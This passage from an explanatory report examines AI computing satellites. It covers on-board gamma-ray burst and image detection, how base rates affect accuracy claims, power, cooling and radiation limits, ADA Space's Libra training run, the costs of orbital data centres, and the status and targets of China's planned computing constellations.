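The most precise accuracy claim for the Three-Body satellites concerns astronomy. Two of them carry detectors for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, extremely bright explosions in distant galaxies. Science and Technology Daily reports that an on-board model identifies the bursts with 99% accuracy. The model has also reportedly cut the data sent down from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, and processing time from hours to seconds.

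The 99% figure comes from press reports. *In-Orbit GRB Identification Using LLM-based model for the CXPD CubeSat* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for the same detectors that scored 100% on simulated data. The test set contained 14,000 bursts and 1,756 samples of background radiation. All the simulated bursts were brighter than the average background, and the researchers attributed the perfect score to how different the two looked. An ordinary neural network with three small hidden layers scored 98%. The researchers left tests on real flight data for future work.

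Even if the 99% comes from real data, its meaning depends on how often bursts occur. In the simulated test set, 89% of samples were bursts. In orbit, the software checks for a burst every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week, and nearly all of those checks should find nothing. If one detectable burst occurred each week, a program that always reported "no burst" would be 99.95% accurate.

Searching pictures for rare objects has the same problem. Suppose a satellite examines 100,000 tiles, of which 100 contain a target. The model finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the empty tiles:

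- It correctly flags 95 of the 100 tiles with a target.
- It also flags 999 of the 99,900 empty tiles.
- Of the 1,094 alerts, only 95 are right, or about 9%.

This model is also 99% accurate by the usual definition, because it classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 tiles correctly. The same model looks much better or worse depending on how common the target is:

| Tiles with a target, out of 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
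|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

An operator counting ships in busy ports could probably trust most of the alerts, but one looking for new wildfires across a whole province could not, and would need to check them further before sending out a fire crew. A second model that removed 90% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones would leave about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones in the example. The improvement would be smaller if both models made the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on the same images.

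The evidence for fast alerts is better for GECAM, an older Chinese mission that also looks for gamma-ray bursts. It sends its alerts through BeiDou's short-message service. *The GECAM Real-Time Burst Alert System* (2023) reports that the alerts reached the ground an average of 45 seconds after detection, and about 95% took less than 67 seconds. These times include on-board processing and delivery.

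### Losing the raw pictures

If a satellite sends down only the results of its analysis, people on the ground cannot find what the model missed. Zhang, Fei and colleagues call this the main limitation of completing the analysis on board. The satellite can send the image later only if it has kept it.

A picture with no ships in it might also have been useful for something else, such as showing the start of an algal bloom that nobody was looking for at the time. Retraining software also requires raw pictures. Szywala and colleagues used 24 to retrain and test theirs.

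Supporters of on-board processing can reply that most of the data is lost anyway. Li Chao, the Three-Body constellation's chief engineer, also puts the loss at 90%, according to 江. If that is right, it is better to have a model choose the most useful tenth than to choose it blindly. But if the satellite had a terabyte of memory, it could hold about 9,000 of the 110-megabyte example scenes, so Supercomputing-1 could plausibly keep its raw pictures for days or weeks and send many of them down later. S·AIDC hasn't said how much memory the satellite has or what happens to the raw pictures.

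JPL's team planned for CogniSAT-6 to send a short summary immediately through other satellites and the complete data later through an ordinary downlink. The user would get a fast answer, and the researchers could check it afterwards against the complete data.

In the meantime, people can check alerts using small image clips. At 45 kilobytes each, clips for all 1,094 alerts in the example would total about 49 megabytes, less than half the size of one full scene. A person could look through them in about an hour and a half at five seconds per clip. This would reveal most of the 999 false alarms, but not the five missed targets.

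Zhang, Fei and colleagues suggest using the model's confidence to pick out uncertain areas for examination on the ground. This would catch some missed targets, though not those where the model was confidently wrong. They also suggest sending a heavily compressed version of the whole scene, from which software on the ground rebuilds an approximate picture. In their test, 1,024 codes represented a picture of 256 × 256 pixels. At 10 bits per code, that is about 1.3 kilobytes, roughly 150 times smaller than the original in ordinary colour. Small details can disappear, and standard measures of picture quality may not show the loss, so this is a poor way to check whether the model has missed a small boat.

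The satellite could also send down a random sample of the tiles in which the model found nothing. This would quickly expose a widespread fault, such as stripes from a bad calibration, but it is an inefficient way to find rare misses. In the example, only five of the 98,906 such tiles contain a target, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them.

Testing the model where the answer is known would be more efficient. Large ships broadcast their positions by radio, so an operator could photograph a busy port, download the full picture and compare the model's results with the ships that were there. Repeating the test in different seasons and at different ports would show whether the model's accuracy was changing.

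## Power, heat and radiation, from one small satellite to a data centre in orbit

A satellite's solar panels supply all its electricity, and the camera, radio and computer have to share it. S·AIDC hasn't published Supercomputing-1's power supply, so this example assumes a small imaging satellite with an average of 100 watts available, or 158 watt-hours per 95-minute orbit. A 50-watt computer that runs for 10 minutes of each orbit would use about 8 watt-hours, or 5% of the total.

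The panels have to produce far more than 100 watts while they are in sunlight. A satellite at 500 km in a mid-morning orbit spends about 35 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, so it has 60 minutes to power its equipment and recharge its battery. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, gives a formula for the output it needs:

panel output = average load ÷ wiring efficiency × [1 + time in shadow ÷ (time in sunlight × battery efficiency)]

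If both efficiencies are 90%, the panels must produce 183 watts. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre near the Earth, so panels that convert 30% of it would need an area of about 0.45 square metres facing the sun directly. A real satellite needs a larger area, because panels wear out and seldom point straight at the sun.

The battery has to supply about 58 watt-hours during each pass through Earth's shadow. It goes through this cycle about 5,500 times a year, and deep discharges would wear it out quickly. If the satellite uses only 30% of the capacity each time, it needs a battery of nearly 200 watt-hours, which weighs about a kilogram.

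Eight watt-hours is enough to search for ships with a small model, but it limits how often a small satellite can use a large one. Ten minutes of imaging produces about 212 of the 20 km square scenes used in earlier examples. If the 40-TOPS computer draws 50 watts, a small detector could search them all in under a minute, using less than 1 watt-hour. Searching a scene would take about 13 joules, while sending it with a 30-watt radio would take 90. Running the 8-billion-parameter model on every scene would take almost 24 hours and 1,180 watt-hours, more than the satellite's supply for seven orbits.

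### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Tom's Hardware lists "constant cold conditions" among the advantages of computing in space, and people often describe space as a source of free cooling. In fact, a vacuum is an excellent insulator, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. A fan is useless without air. The heat has to travel through metal or liquid to an outside surface, which then gives it off as infrared light:

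P = εσAT⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, A is the area in square metres and T is the surface temperature in kelvin. The emissivity, ε, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. One square metre at 300 K (27 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 410 watts.

That figure does not subtract the heat the surface absorbs. White paint that absorbs 20% of sunlight would take in 272 watts per square metre if it faced the sun, leaving about 140 watts of cooling. The Earth also gives off infrared light and reflects sunlight onto the satellite, so a radiator works best on a side that faces away from both the Earth and the sun. Turyshev calculates that if a radiator absorbs 40% as much heat as it emits, it needs 67% more area than one that absorbs none.

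The claim about cold is partly true. A radiator facing deep space receives almost no heat back and needs no cooling water, but the operator still has to build and launch it.

A small satellite can easily shed its computer's heat. A 50-watt computer running continuously needs about 0.12 square metres of radiator, and a cube with 50 cm sides has 1.5 square metres of outer surface. Short runs are even easier to cool. Ten minutes at 50 watts releases 30,000 joules, which would warm a 5 kg aluminium plate by less than 7 °C even if no heat escaped. The plate then has 85 minutes to cool before the next run.

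The harder part is moving heat from the chip to the radiator plate. If each watt raises the chip 0.5 °C above the plate, a 50-watt chip runs 25 °C hotter than the plate. During a long run the plate warms too, and the chip eventually has to slow down or stop, as happened with the vision-language model that Li and colleagues describe.

### Radiation

The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons, and satellites are also exposed to cosmic rays and particles from the sun. One particle passing through a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, which engineers call a bit flip. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In the earlier example of an 8-bit model with values from −2 to 2, flipping the lowest bit changes a value by 0.016 and flipping the highest changes it by 2. One wrong value among millions may make no visible difference, but it stays wrong for every later picture until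 the computer reloads the model.

A particle can also open an unintended path for current through a chip. This fault, called latch-up, can destroy the chip unless a protective circuit quickly cuts the power. Radiation also causes gradual damage by building up charge in the chip's insulating layers. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads.

Many military satellites use radiation-hardened chips. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that these are expensive, come from very few suppliers and have much less computing power than modern AI chips. An operator who wants to run AI models therefore has good reason to use commercial chips and protect them in other ways:

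- Error-correcting memory typically stores 8 extra bits for every 64, enough to repair one flipped bit in the group or detect two.
- The computer can regularly read through its memory and repair single flips before a second one hits the same group. Engineers call this scrubbing.
- Running a calculation twice and comparing the answers can reveal errors in the processor, which memory correction misses.
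- A separate timer can restart a computer that has stopped responding.
- Aluminium shielding reduces the dose.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding function by function which parts need hardened chips. A satellite can tolerate losing one picture, but not losing control of its orientation, so a crash would do more harm in a design like Tianzhi-2D's shared computer. Li and colleagues also suggest adjusting protection to the conditions, for example by scrubbing more often where radiation is stronger. An imaging satellite could switch off its AI chip over the South Atlantic, where the trapped particles come closest to the ground.

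The most detailed radiation test of a commercial AI chip comes from Google. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes exposing a Trillium TPU, one of the company's data-centre chips, to a proton beam. The team expects a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium in a sun-synchronous orbit to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. In the test, the chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested.

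Temporary faults were more common. The table converts the measured doses into time in orbit, assuming the chip runs continuously and receives 150 rads a year.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Average time between faults |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | About 17 rads | 6 weeks |
| Memory error that the chip couldn't correct | 44 rads | 3½ months |
| Crash caused by the host computer's memory | 400 rads | 2 years 8 months |
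| Crash caused by the host computer's processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rads | 33 years |

These rates are very low for image analysis. If Supercomputing-1's chip had the same error rate and ran for 10 minutes per orbit, radiation would cause one unnoticed wrong result about every 13 months, far less often than the model would make ordinary mistakes.

The gradual damage deserves more attention. Turyshev cites a dose of about 5,000 rads over five years at 600 km behind 3.5 mm of aluminium, nearly seven times Google's figure for thicker shielding. At that rate, the TPU's memory would take about two years to reach the dose at which it behaved irregularly. A 10 mm aluminium box around a computer measuring 20 × 20 × 10 cm weighs a little over 4 kg, compared with 1.5 kg for a 3.5 mm box, so a small satellite could probably carry the extra shielding. The proton test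 is also weaker evidence about latch-up, because heavier cosmic-ray particles trigger latch-up more easily than protons do.

Errors become a bigger problem when thousands of chips train one model together. At the error rate Google measured, 10,000 chips would produce about ten unnoticed wrong results an hour, and errors in training carry over into later steps. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider the rate acceptable for inference but say that training needs more study.

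### Libra's 45-minute training run

By the same radiator formula, a 10-kilowatt computer at 300 K needs about 24 square metres of radiating surface. A 12-square-metre panel provides this if both sides can radiate to space unobstructed. A panel that size is too large for the body of a small satellite, so it has to unfold after launch.

The computer also needs about 25 square metres of solar panel if it is always in sunlight. A satellite can stay in almost continuous sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. In a mid-morning orbit, the computer would need about 45 square metres of panel and nearly 100 kg of batteries. But an ordinary camera in a dawn-dusk orbit sees the ground in dim light with long shadows, because the sun is near the horizon. This is a practical reason to put a powerful computer and the camera on separate satellites and connect them by laser.

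ADA Space's Libra satellite is a test of computing at this scale. *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026) reports that it was one of eight satellites the company launched on 14 October 2026 to test training in orbit, laser links and liquid cooling. ADA Space designed the new satellites to fly near the line between day and night, according to Xataka's *La carrera por la inteligencia artificial ya no se libra solo*.

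The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested Libra and released results in November. Global Times reports that the satellite trained an AI model continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds and that the model's error rate fell steadily. Libra has a nominal speed of 32 petaflops, or 32,000 trillion operations per second, using 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). That is about 800 times the peak rating of Tianzhi-2D's computer.

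Libra carried out every step of training in orbit. It measured the model's errors, calculated how each number in the model contributed to them, and adjusted all of those numbers, which engineers call full-parameter training.

It is less clear which model Libra trained for 45 minutes. The company's release of 26 November (Adaspace, 2026) lists the 45-minute run separately from training and inference with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model with about 32 billion parameters. A second Adaspace release says Libra did full-parameter training on Qwen3-32B, but it also lists the 45-minute run separately. Xataka reported the two as one experiment.

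Even if Libra did train Qwen3-32B for the whole run, it could only have adjusted an existing model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). At 30% of its nominal speed, Libra could process about 130 million tokens in 45 minutes. Alibaba trained the original Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take Libra more than 20 years of continuous running to process.

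The cooling result is potentially more important, but harder to judge. ADA Space says its liquid cooling and unfolding radiator worked normally and can support continuous loads of about 10 kilowatts. Neither release gives the power Libra actually used or the temperatures it reached. If it used 10 kilowatts throughout, it produced about 27 million joules of heat, enough to warm 500 kg of aluminium by 60 °C, and the radiator must have removed most of that heat. At 2 kilowatts, the same metal would have warmed by only 12 °C, making the run a much weaker test. A graph of power and temperature over several orbits would show how well the cooling worked.

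ADA Space compares Libra's run with about 15 minutes for Google's prototype satellite, and says heat was the main limit there. Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip* gives about 20 minutes and attributes the limit to electricity. Google's satellite carries four TPUs but generates only 1 kilowatt, so it can run only one chip at a time. Libra's longer run is an achievement, but ADA Space is comparing a satellite with 10-kilowatt cooling to a much smaller test vehicle.

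The run was also too short to test resistance to radiation. If Libra had 20 chips with the TPU's error rate, the chance of an unnoticed wrong result in 45 minutes would be only about 1.5%. According to Adaspace, the academy concluded that the approach is "initially feasible".

### Scaling up to a data centre

An orbital data centre would sell large amounts of computing, including to customers whose data originates on the ground. Turyshev calculates the equipment needed to supply 1 megawatt to its computers, a hundred times the load Libra's cooling is designed to handle. The solar panels would cover about 5,640 square metres, most of a football pitch, and the radiators 2,500. The whole system would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes. Most proposals divide such loads between many satellites. SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite, for example, would use up to 150 kilowatts for computing, according to Tom's Hardware.

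Some of the large numbers in this debate are less alarming than they look. Brookings cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiator, but the area is large because the data centre is large. A radiator of that size, about 200,000 square metres, could radiate 82 megawatts from one side at 300 K.

Whether cooling makes orbital data centres impractical depends mostly on how much the radiators weigh. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns in *Data Centers in Space* (2026) that space doesn't cool computers efficiently and that nobody has proved cooling at this scale. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) is more optimistic, estimating that new carbon-fibre radiators could remove about 175 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station. At those rates, a 10-kilowatt computer would need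 57 kg of the new radiators or 770 kg of the existing ones. Forethought expects cooling to make up only 2–5% of the total cost, but nobody has flown radiators like these on the scale required.

Hotter radiators can be smaller, because raising the temperature from 300 K to 350 K increases the heat radiated per square metre by 85%. But 350 K is 77 °C, and Forethought says modern AI chips slow down at about 83–85 °C. That gap is too small for the temperature difference needed between the chip and the radiator, so Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40–60 °C.

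Communication limits the kinds of work the data centre could do. Turyshev's example satellite has a 200-gigabit-per-second laser link, but it is in view of a ground station only 20% of the time and loses more time to clouds and other interruptions, so its average rate is about 26 gigabits per second. That would be plenty for written questions and answers, but not enough for customers who constantly move huge files.

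Training a large model across many satellites also needs very fast links between them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose flying 81 satellites in a cluster 2 km across, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart, connected at about 10 terabits per second. Commercial satellite lasers reach 1 to 100 gigabits per second. In a laboratory, the researchers sent 800 gigabits per second in one direction over a short distance. Forethought expects early orbital data centres to do only inference.

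### What it would cost

The main attraction of a data centre in orbit is sunlight. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. It also generates power day and night, so the operator needs few batteries. On the ground, new data centres in many parts of the US can wait up to five years for a grid connection. Operators can also generate electricity on site, which Forethought notes is how xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

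Launch is the largest extra expense. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate it per kilowatt and year:

annual launch cost per kilowatt = mass ÷ power × launch price ÷ lifetime

Their best example is SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kg, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, launching it costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, that would fall to $810, within the $570 to $3,000 that US data centres pay for electricity. A OneWeb satellite, which generates much less power for its weight, would still cost $7,500 per kilowatt per year at the lower launch price.

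This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite. Turyshev includes it, starting from the $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt that companies spend on the building, power and cooling for a data centre on the ground. To match that cost, an orbital data centre weighing 40 kg per kilowatt would have to be built and launched for $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Ground links, operations and failures would add to the cost.

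Forethought compares the full cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre over five years. It assumes $25.6 billion for computers in every case, so the last column shows the costs that depend on location.

| Scenario | Total, billions of dollars | Without the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Ground, on-site solar and gas | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
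| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment, so launch price doesn't explain the whole difference. Even the cheapest orbital case costs only about 18% less than the cheapest ground option, because computers make up most of the cost. Forethought puts current launch prices at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, well above any in the table.

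Getting to $100 per kilogram depends on SpaceX's Starship. Forethought calculates about $93 if SpaceX can fly each booster and upper stage ten times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues extend the historical trend, in which SpaceX's prices fell by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. On that trend, reaching $200 by about 2035 would take about 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year. Forethought says current US approvals allow 145 a year. Chinese companies would wait longer for a comparable rocket of their own, since Forethought doesn't expect the Long March 9 to fly before 2030.

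Another weakness is that failed chips can't be replaced in orbit as they can on the ground, so the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, based on the failure rate in a large Meta cluster, which would leave 38% of them dead after five years. To account for this, it adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. That seems too much if the operator lets capacity decline, because the satellites would still deliver about 80% of their original capacity on average over the five years. Making up the difference would cost about 25% more. Turyshev's formula gives a similar penalty, 27%, for losses of 10% a year.

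Chips also become outdated. If new chips on the ground become 20% more efficient each year, Turyshev's penalty rises from 27% to 93%. A ground operator can install new chips in the same building, while an orbital operator has to launch new panels and radiators along with the chips.

Forecasts for orbital data centres differ mainly over future launch prices and equipment weight. BCG (2026) estimates that they would today cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground ones, and considers them unlikely to compete on cost even after realistic improvements. Bain & Company thinks they could begin to grow in the early 2030s. Forethought doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but considers a large share possible later in the decade. In all the cost estimates, ground data centres are cheaper at current prices.

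### Why image analysis is a different business

A satellite that analyses its own pictures doesn't have to compete with data centres on the price of computing. It already needs solar panels, a radio and a body for its camera, so the computer adds only its cost and a little weight. At $3,600 per kilogram, launching a computer that weighs 5 kg with its shielding would cost $18,000. An orbital data centre has to earn back the cost of the entire satellite by selling computing.

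The raw data are also already in orbit, so customers don't have to send them up from the ground. Turyshev considers this kind of processing a credible early use of computers in space, and GAO says small systems that process data collected in space may be closer to maturity than large data centres. *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, an article in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, likewise argues that replacing ground data centres isn't the main value of computing in space.

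On-board analysis can save money even when it doesn't deliver results much sooner. Zhao and colleagues report that renting an antenna costs $22 a minute, so four 8-minute passes a day would cost about $257,000 a year. If sending 90% less data cut antenna time by the same proportion, the operator would save about $230,000 a year. An operator that also wanted the raw pictures would save less, and one with its own antennas might save almost nothing.

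None of this would turn a fleet of imaging satellites into a data centre. If each of S·AIDC's planned thousand satellites carried a 40-TOPS computer, their combined peak would be 40 POPS, only slightly more than Libra's nominal speed. If limited electricity meant the computers could run for only 10 minutes per orbit, the fleet would average about 4 POPS.

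## China's other computing satellites and the policy behind them

Chinese organisations have announced at least seven large constellations of computing satellites, including S·AIDC's. The six with published sizes would total nearly 8,900 satellites. About 25 were in orbit in early December 2026, several of them mainly to test equipment. The table gives each project's own figures.

| Constellation | Main backers | In orbit | Planned | Stated computing power | Target date |
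|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Body | Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | 14, including 12 shared with Star Compute | 1,000 | 5 POPS for the first 12; 1,000 POPS when complete | About 2032 |
| Star Compute | ADA Space, Chengdu | 20, including the same 12 | 2,800 | Nearly 50 POPS now | About 1,000 by 2030, the rest by 2035 |
| Xingshu | Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan, with Fudan University | None reported | 1,000 | 32 POPS by 2027; about 1,000 POPS when complete | 2032 |
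| Tianzhi | A national key laboratory and a Beijing company | Test satellites, launched from 2018 | 2,000 | 40 TOPS on a 2023 satellite | About 2031 |
| Nebula (中科星云) | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Hefei funds, listed companies | None under its own name | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Space.IDC | STAR.VISION and Dongfang Xinglian | None | Over 1,080 | 40 to 1,000 petaflops per satellite | First launch in late 2027, the rest by 2035 |
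| S·AIDC's constellation | S·AIDC, Beijing | 1 | About 1,000 | Not published | Not published |

### What is in orbit

The twelve satellites launched in May 2025 appear in two rows because they belong to two projects. Science and Technology Daily reported at the time that they were the first group of both ADA Space's Star Compute and Zhejiang Lab's Three-Body. The lab's policy is not to build or own satellites, according to Zhejiang Online. It works with companies and universities instead, so a satellite can be part of a company's fleet and also run the lab's models. Adding the two rows gives 34 satellites instead of the actual 22 because it counts these twelve twice.

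Even 14 is a slightly high count for Three-Body. Zhejiang Online counts two satellites from a July 2026 launch as part of the constellation's "innovation ecosystem", one that tests a Chinese-made graphics processor and one that runs weather models. Sing Tao Headline, reporting the same launch, connects only the first to Three-Body.

Differences in translation make it unclear whether Xingshu's satellites have been launched into orbit. On 18 July 2026, Xingshu's developer presented the project's first constellation at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. United Daily News uses the verb 發布, which means to release or unveil. A Reuters report, carried in Spanish by El Destape as *Firma china Shanghai Xingshu lanza primera constelación de su proyecto de computación*, said the company had announced that it had "launched" the constellation. That could refer to a product launch,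 but Mediasat later wrote that Xingshu had launched its first satellites in July.

A real launch six days after the event may have added to the confusion. It carried a satellite running Fuxi, a weather model from Fudan University. Xingshu's first group is supposed to include a "Fuxi" weather satellite too, along with one satellite for computing and one for imaging. But no launch report describes any satellite on that rocket as Xingshu's.

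Nebula has no satellites under its own name either, though its partners do. Two radar satellites launched on 29 November 2026 can each perform more than 200 trillion operations a second, according to IT之家's *银河航天两颗智能 SAR 卫星发射成功，单星算力超 200TOPS* (2026). One of the companies that founded Nebula uses them. They belong to the "space cloud", a wider programme in which the Chinese Academy of Sciences wants imaging, communications and computing satellites to share work. Nebula is supposed to turn that programme into a business.

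Chenguang-1, the satellite with eight processor cards, is also in orbit but belongs to none of the seven constellations. It is the first test for an orbital data centre that a Beijing institute wants to build. IT之家 gives its speed as 25,000 TOPS (25 POPS), five times the combined figure for the first twelve Three-Body satellites. The institute favours a few very large spacecraft of at least 100 kilowatts each over a fleet of small ones. On 27 November it opened Chenguang-1 to universities and companies that want to test their own models in orbit.

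Supercomputing-1 is therefore hard to rank. It is in orbit, which puts S·AIDC ahead of Xingshu and Space.IDC, but those two have at least published computing targets and dates.

### What the computing figures mean

The widely repeated figure of 744 TOPS per satellite for Three-Body can't apply to all of the first twelve satellites. At that speed, the twelve would have a combined 8.9 POPS, but Shine's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* gives 5 POPS, an average of about 417 TOPS per satellite. Zhejiang Online resolves the discrepancy by describing 744 TOPS as the highest figure for any one satellite.

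Reports also disagree about Three-Body's final goal for computing power. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) gives 1,000 POPS, which is 10¹⁸ operations a second, or one quintillion. EHangzhou gives 100 quintillion, which is a hundred times too high. The mistake probably came from translating 百亿亿, which Zhejiang Online uses for the same goal. It means 100 × 10⁸ × 10⁸, or 10¹⁸, but a translator could easily have kept the "hundred" and turned the rest into "quintillion".

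The thousand satellites planned for Three-Body would together perform one quintillion operations a second, which about 500 Nvidia H100s could match. The H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a peak of about 2 quadrillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. Large data centres on the ground have more than 100,000 such chips. Three-Body could still be very useful for analysing its own images, which takes little computing, but it wouldn't noticeably add to China's general computing supply.

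ADA Space's total of nearly 50 POPS mixes two measures. TOPS and POPS usually count operations on 8-bit integers, which are evenly spaced. Libra's 32 petaflops are operations on 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are closer together near zero and cover a wider range. That makes them better suited to training, where many adjustments are tiny. Some chips perform both kinds of operation at the same rate, but others don't, so converting one figure into the other requires knowing the chip.

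Adaspace doesn't explain how it reached the total. If it counted Libra's 32 petaflops as 32 POPS and added 5 POPS for the first twelve satellites, the other seven satellites launched in October would provide about 13 POPS between them. Libra would then provide almost two-thirds of the constellation's computing power.

Precision makes an even bigger difference in comparisons with supercomputers, whose operators normally quote petaflops for 64-bit numbers. An H100 is about 30 times faster at 8 bits than at 64. Manufacturers can also double a chip's rating by assuming that half the numbers in a model are zero and can be skipped. A satellite's peak speed means little unless the precision is given, and it doesn't show how long the power supply and cooling can sustain that speed.

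Some of the long-term targets would need far larger satellites than today's. Xinhua reports that Star Compute's 400 training satellites are supposed to reach "the million-petaflop level", or about 2,500 petaflops each, which is 78 times Libra's nominal speed. If Libra needs the full 10 kilowatts that its cooling can handle, a training satellite with the same efficiency would need about 780 kilowatts. SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would have 150 kilowatts. Better chips could narrow the gap, but probably not close it by themselves.

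Space.IDC's figures are easier to believe, at least for its first satellite model. Mediasat reports 40 to 60 petaflops from 11.5 kilowatts of solar power, a ratio only modestly better than Libra's if both satellites' petaflops figures are for 8-bit numbers. The largest model would have 140-kilowatt panels and up to 1,000 petaflops. More than 720 satellites would collect data and run trained AI models, and more than 360 others would supply heavier computing over laser links.

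The Beijing institute's data-centre plan is the most extreme. According to Yicai's *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center*, the institute aimed to reach 1,000 petaflops within three years and 400,000 by 2030. At Libra's efficiency, 400,000 petaflops would take 125 megawatts. Scaling up Turyshev's estimates for a 1-megawatt system gives about 0.7 square kilometres of solar panels and at least 4,200 tonnes of equipment. The panel area matches the institute's description of a spacecraft on the scale of a square kilometre. Kinetica-1 would need about 2,800 flights to lift the equipment, so building it by 2030 isn't realistic.

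### How fast the constellations would have to grow

Three-Body has already missed a target. Shine reported in May 2025 that Zhejiang Lab and its partners planned to deploy more than 50 computing satellites that year. In July 2026, Zhejiang Online reported that the control room's screen showed just over ten. Meeting the later goal of 100 satellites by 2027 would require another 86 by the end of that year, or six to seven a month from now on. The lab has made better progress with software, going from 10 AI models in orbit in April 2026 to 20 by late July.

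Deng reports that ADA Space wants about 1,000 satellites in commercial operation before 2030, which means launching 26 a month for the next three years. The company planned to launch its second and third groups in 2026, and the eight satellites launched in October were only the first batch of the second group.

Other plans leave most launches until their last two years. In August 2026 an engineer on the Tianzhi project told Science and Technology Daily that the team plans 100 satellites within three years and hopes for 2,000 within five. That would mean launching about 18 satellites a week in the last two years. IT之家's *上海“星枢计划”目标 2032 年完成千星部署，百万级 TOPS 算力上天* (2026) gives Xingshu's timetable as 150 satellites at the end of 2030 and 1,000 at the end of 2032. These plans depend on cheap reusable rockets being ready on time, and S·AIDC's plan presumably does too.

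Xingshu's 2030 fleet would have 50 computing satellites and 100 "edge" satellites, which collect data and do some of the processing themselves. The edge group would consist of 24 optical, 48 radar and 28 weather satellites. By 2032 the plan has 800 computing satellites and 200 edge satellites. That many edge satellites are unlikely to produce enough work for 800 computing satellites, so the later fleet makes sense only if customers send data up from the ground.

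Chinese planners use 天数天算 for the business of computing in space on data from space, and 地数天算 for the business of computing in space on data from the ground. The Beijing institute plans to start with the first and move on to the second, and *注册资本达15亿元，谁在切入“太空算力网”建设？* (冀, 2026) describes a similar path for Nebula. Supercomputing-1 belongs to the first stage because it processes images from its own camera.

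A thousand satellites would be valuable at that stage even with modest computers. Zhejiang Lab expects that by about 2032 a Three-Body satellite will pass over any place on Earth every three minutes. A thousand satellites could achieve this if "over" means within about 200 km. Each would sweep a strip 400 km wide at 7.1 km a second, and together they would cover an area equal to the Earth's surface in 180 seconds. A fleet that dense would nearly eliminate the long wait for a camera to pass over, though clouds and darkness would still block an ordinary camera's view.

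### Beijing's innovation centre and national policy

Coverage of Supercomputing-1 often mentions a new Space Computing Industry Innovation Center. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology approved the center, according to *Beijing's first space computing center approved in Haidian* (Guo, 2026). Tom's Hardware, which dated the approval to early June 2026, attributed it only to "the Chinese government". The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications leads the center together with companies, and Haidian, the district where it is located, supports it.

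Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026) called the centre the capital's first, but when it opened on 29 June, the Beijing government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) described it as China's first. The centre has a committee of 30 experts and an alliance with 108 prospective members. China Securities Journal reports that the company Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian runs the centre, which will organise joint research, share test facilities, help to write standards and look for commercial uses.

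Shared testing could help a small company more than the committees do. The centre has released a trial version of a platform that connects satellites, ground stations and simulators, so a company can test its software before launching a satellite. Two new ground stations, in Beijing and Hefei, began operating at the opening. The other stations are also in China, in the east and south, so the new ones add capacity but do little to shorten the long daily gaps when a satellite isn't visible from China. The official account gives no budget for any of this, and no report says that S·AIDC receives money from the centre.

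National policy is at an earlier stage. Xinhua reported in April 2026 that the China National Space Administration had begun a feasibility study for a state computing constellation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has promised to support research into radiation-resistant chips and laser links, and to develop standards for hardware, software, networks and security. Common standards would matter a great deal to seven separate constellations, because satellites with incompatible laser terminals can't relay each other's results.

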